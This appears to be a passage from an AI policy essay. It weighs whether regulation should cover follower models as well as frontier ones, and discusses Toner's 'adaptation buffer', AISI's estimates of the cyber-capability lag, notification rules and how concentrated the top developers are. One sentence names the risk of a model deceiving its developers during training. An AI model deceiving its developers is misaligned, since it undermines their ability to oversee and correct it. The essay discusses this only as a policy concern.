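The options that cover GLM-5.2 apply broadly, depend on the company's past models, or test what the model can do. The two based on a company's finances don't cover it. That may not be a flaw, because some people think the law shouldn't apply to followers.

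### Whether followers need rules of their own

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that regulators should concentrate on the most advanced models because new dangers will probably appear there first. On this view, when a follower reaches the same level six months later, regulators have already seen what such a model can do. Defenders have had some time to respond, and they have better models to help them. Regulators who spend their limited expertise on followers may miss the next danger from the most advanced models.

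The opposing view is that a dangerous capability stays dangerous when it becomes common. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government can learn how fast AI is advancing by watching the largest training runs, but if it wants to stop a novice from hacking the power grid, it has to worry about every model that can help, including cheap ones.

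A follower can be more dangerous than the leader. In an invented example, one user in a million wants help with an attack. A closed model with 100 million users has 100 such users, and its safeguards stop 99 of them. An open-weight model with a million users has one, and nothing stops that person, so each model leads to one attack. In practice the open model would probably attract more than its share of attackers, because they would choose the one without safeguards.

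It doesn't follow that governments should try to stop followers from catching up. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. Toner, replying to them, thinks this can't work for long. She compares it to a world where a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with enough soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

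In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also think that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want governments to do more to reduce the harm from widespread capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree, though they want rules for the leading developers. They call for massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous models spread, and fear that strict limits on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty.

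So both sides can accept that rules for the leaders are useful and that rules for followers are hard to enforce. They disagree about how much protection the leaders' head start provides. Toner thinks better models can partly defend against older ones in some cases. That seems right for software companies that can use a new model to find and fix their own bugs within days. It is less convincing for a hospital or water company with old systems, because a better model doesn't protect those systems until someone uses it to repair them.

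### The lag as preparation time

Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. AISI similarly describes the lag in cyber capability as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

AISI saw jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Counting from the end of that month, followers would catch up at the end of August if the lag is four months, or at the end of December if it is eight.

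| Date | Event | With a lag of 4 months | With a lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of April 2026 | Both closed models exist | 4 months left | 8 months left |
| Second half of July | AISI publishes its estimate of the lag | About 6 weeks left | About 5 months left |
| 29 August | The EU's AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | Time is up | 4 months left |
| 10 November | New York opens its registration portal | Over for more than 2 months | 7 weeks left |
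| 1 January 2027 | New York's registration duty begins | Over for 4 months | Just over |

If followers take eight months to catch up, a government could read AISI's warning in July and still have time to fund repairs at the most exposed organisations. If they take four, it would mostly have to rely on work already under way. In either case, New York's register comes too late to help with April's models, though it may help with later ones.

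AISI measured its lag against models from before the April jumps, so these dates are not predictions. In July, Kimi K3 was still much worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, which suggests there was some time left. Amateurs may have to wait longer than well-funded groups, until a smaller model that runs on a home computer can do the same work.

Toner suggests gaining time to prepare by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, for instance by keeping new frontier models closed for a while, or by predicting the capability earlier. She thinks the time for preparation has already started for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI has warned that its models were close to having that capability.

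Early notice from developers could give defenders useful extra time. SemiAnalysis' estimate of the delay before Claude Fable's release implies that Anthropic finished Mythos around mid-February. If defenders had learned then what the model could do, they would have gained about ten weeks, extending a four-month window to more than six months. Notification rules are therefore more valuable when the lag is short. The EU can require notice before training starts, although a compute figure alone is a poor guide to which new skills a model will have.

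The time needed depends on the work. For cyberattacks, Toner's examples include helping infrastructure operators improve their security, building new defensive tools and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She presents these as illustrations and says she isn't an expert in either field. A government can order masks within four months but can't develop a universal flu vaccine in eight, so the slowest measures have to start before any model has the capability.

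Toner admits the strategy may fail. Several new threats could arrive at once, or the repairs could be too difficult. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes existing open-weight models much better at hacking. In that case there would be no buffer, because attackers would already have the weights.

### When a small group at the top is enough

The number of developers at the top may stay small or shrink, and for some purposes only those developers matter. Kumar and Manning estimate how concentrated the top could be from the share of each year's training compute that goes into the largest model. At most two developers can train models of that size if one model takes half the compute, and at most twenty can if it takes a twentieth. The share has mostly been between 10% and 50% in recent years.

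Kumar and Manning expected more developers to join the largest training runs, and gave xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers. Of the three, only xAI was still near the frontier in May 2026, and it is no longer an independent company. Meta's recovery shows that a rich company can get back into the leading group, but not that a new one can enter.

Governments can also help keep the group small. Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a world-class computing cluster.

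If the group stays small, the few-developers premise may still hold for new dangers, though not for old ones. Supervising the leaders would give governments their first look at each new capability, so they could start preparing for it. It would also cover risks that arise inside leading companies before any release, such as a model that deceives its developers during training. Toner explicitly leaves the risk of losing control of AI out of her argument because she is less confident that society can adapt to it.

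This narrower premise also has weak points. It depends on the leaders telling regulators about models they don't release, since outsiders can't test them. Some new dangers may also start with other developers. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biology models generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones, which puts them within reach of many more developers. A new biological capability could therefore come from a laboratory that has never built a frontier model.
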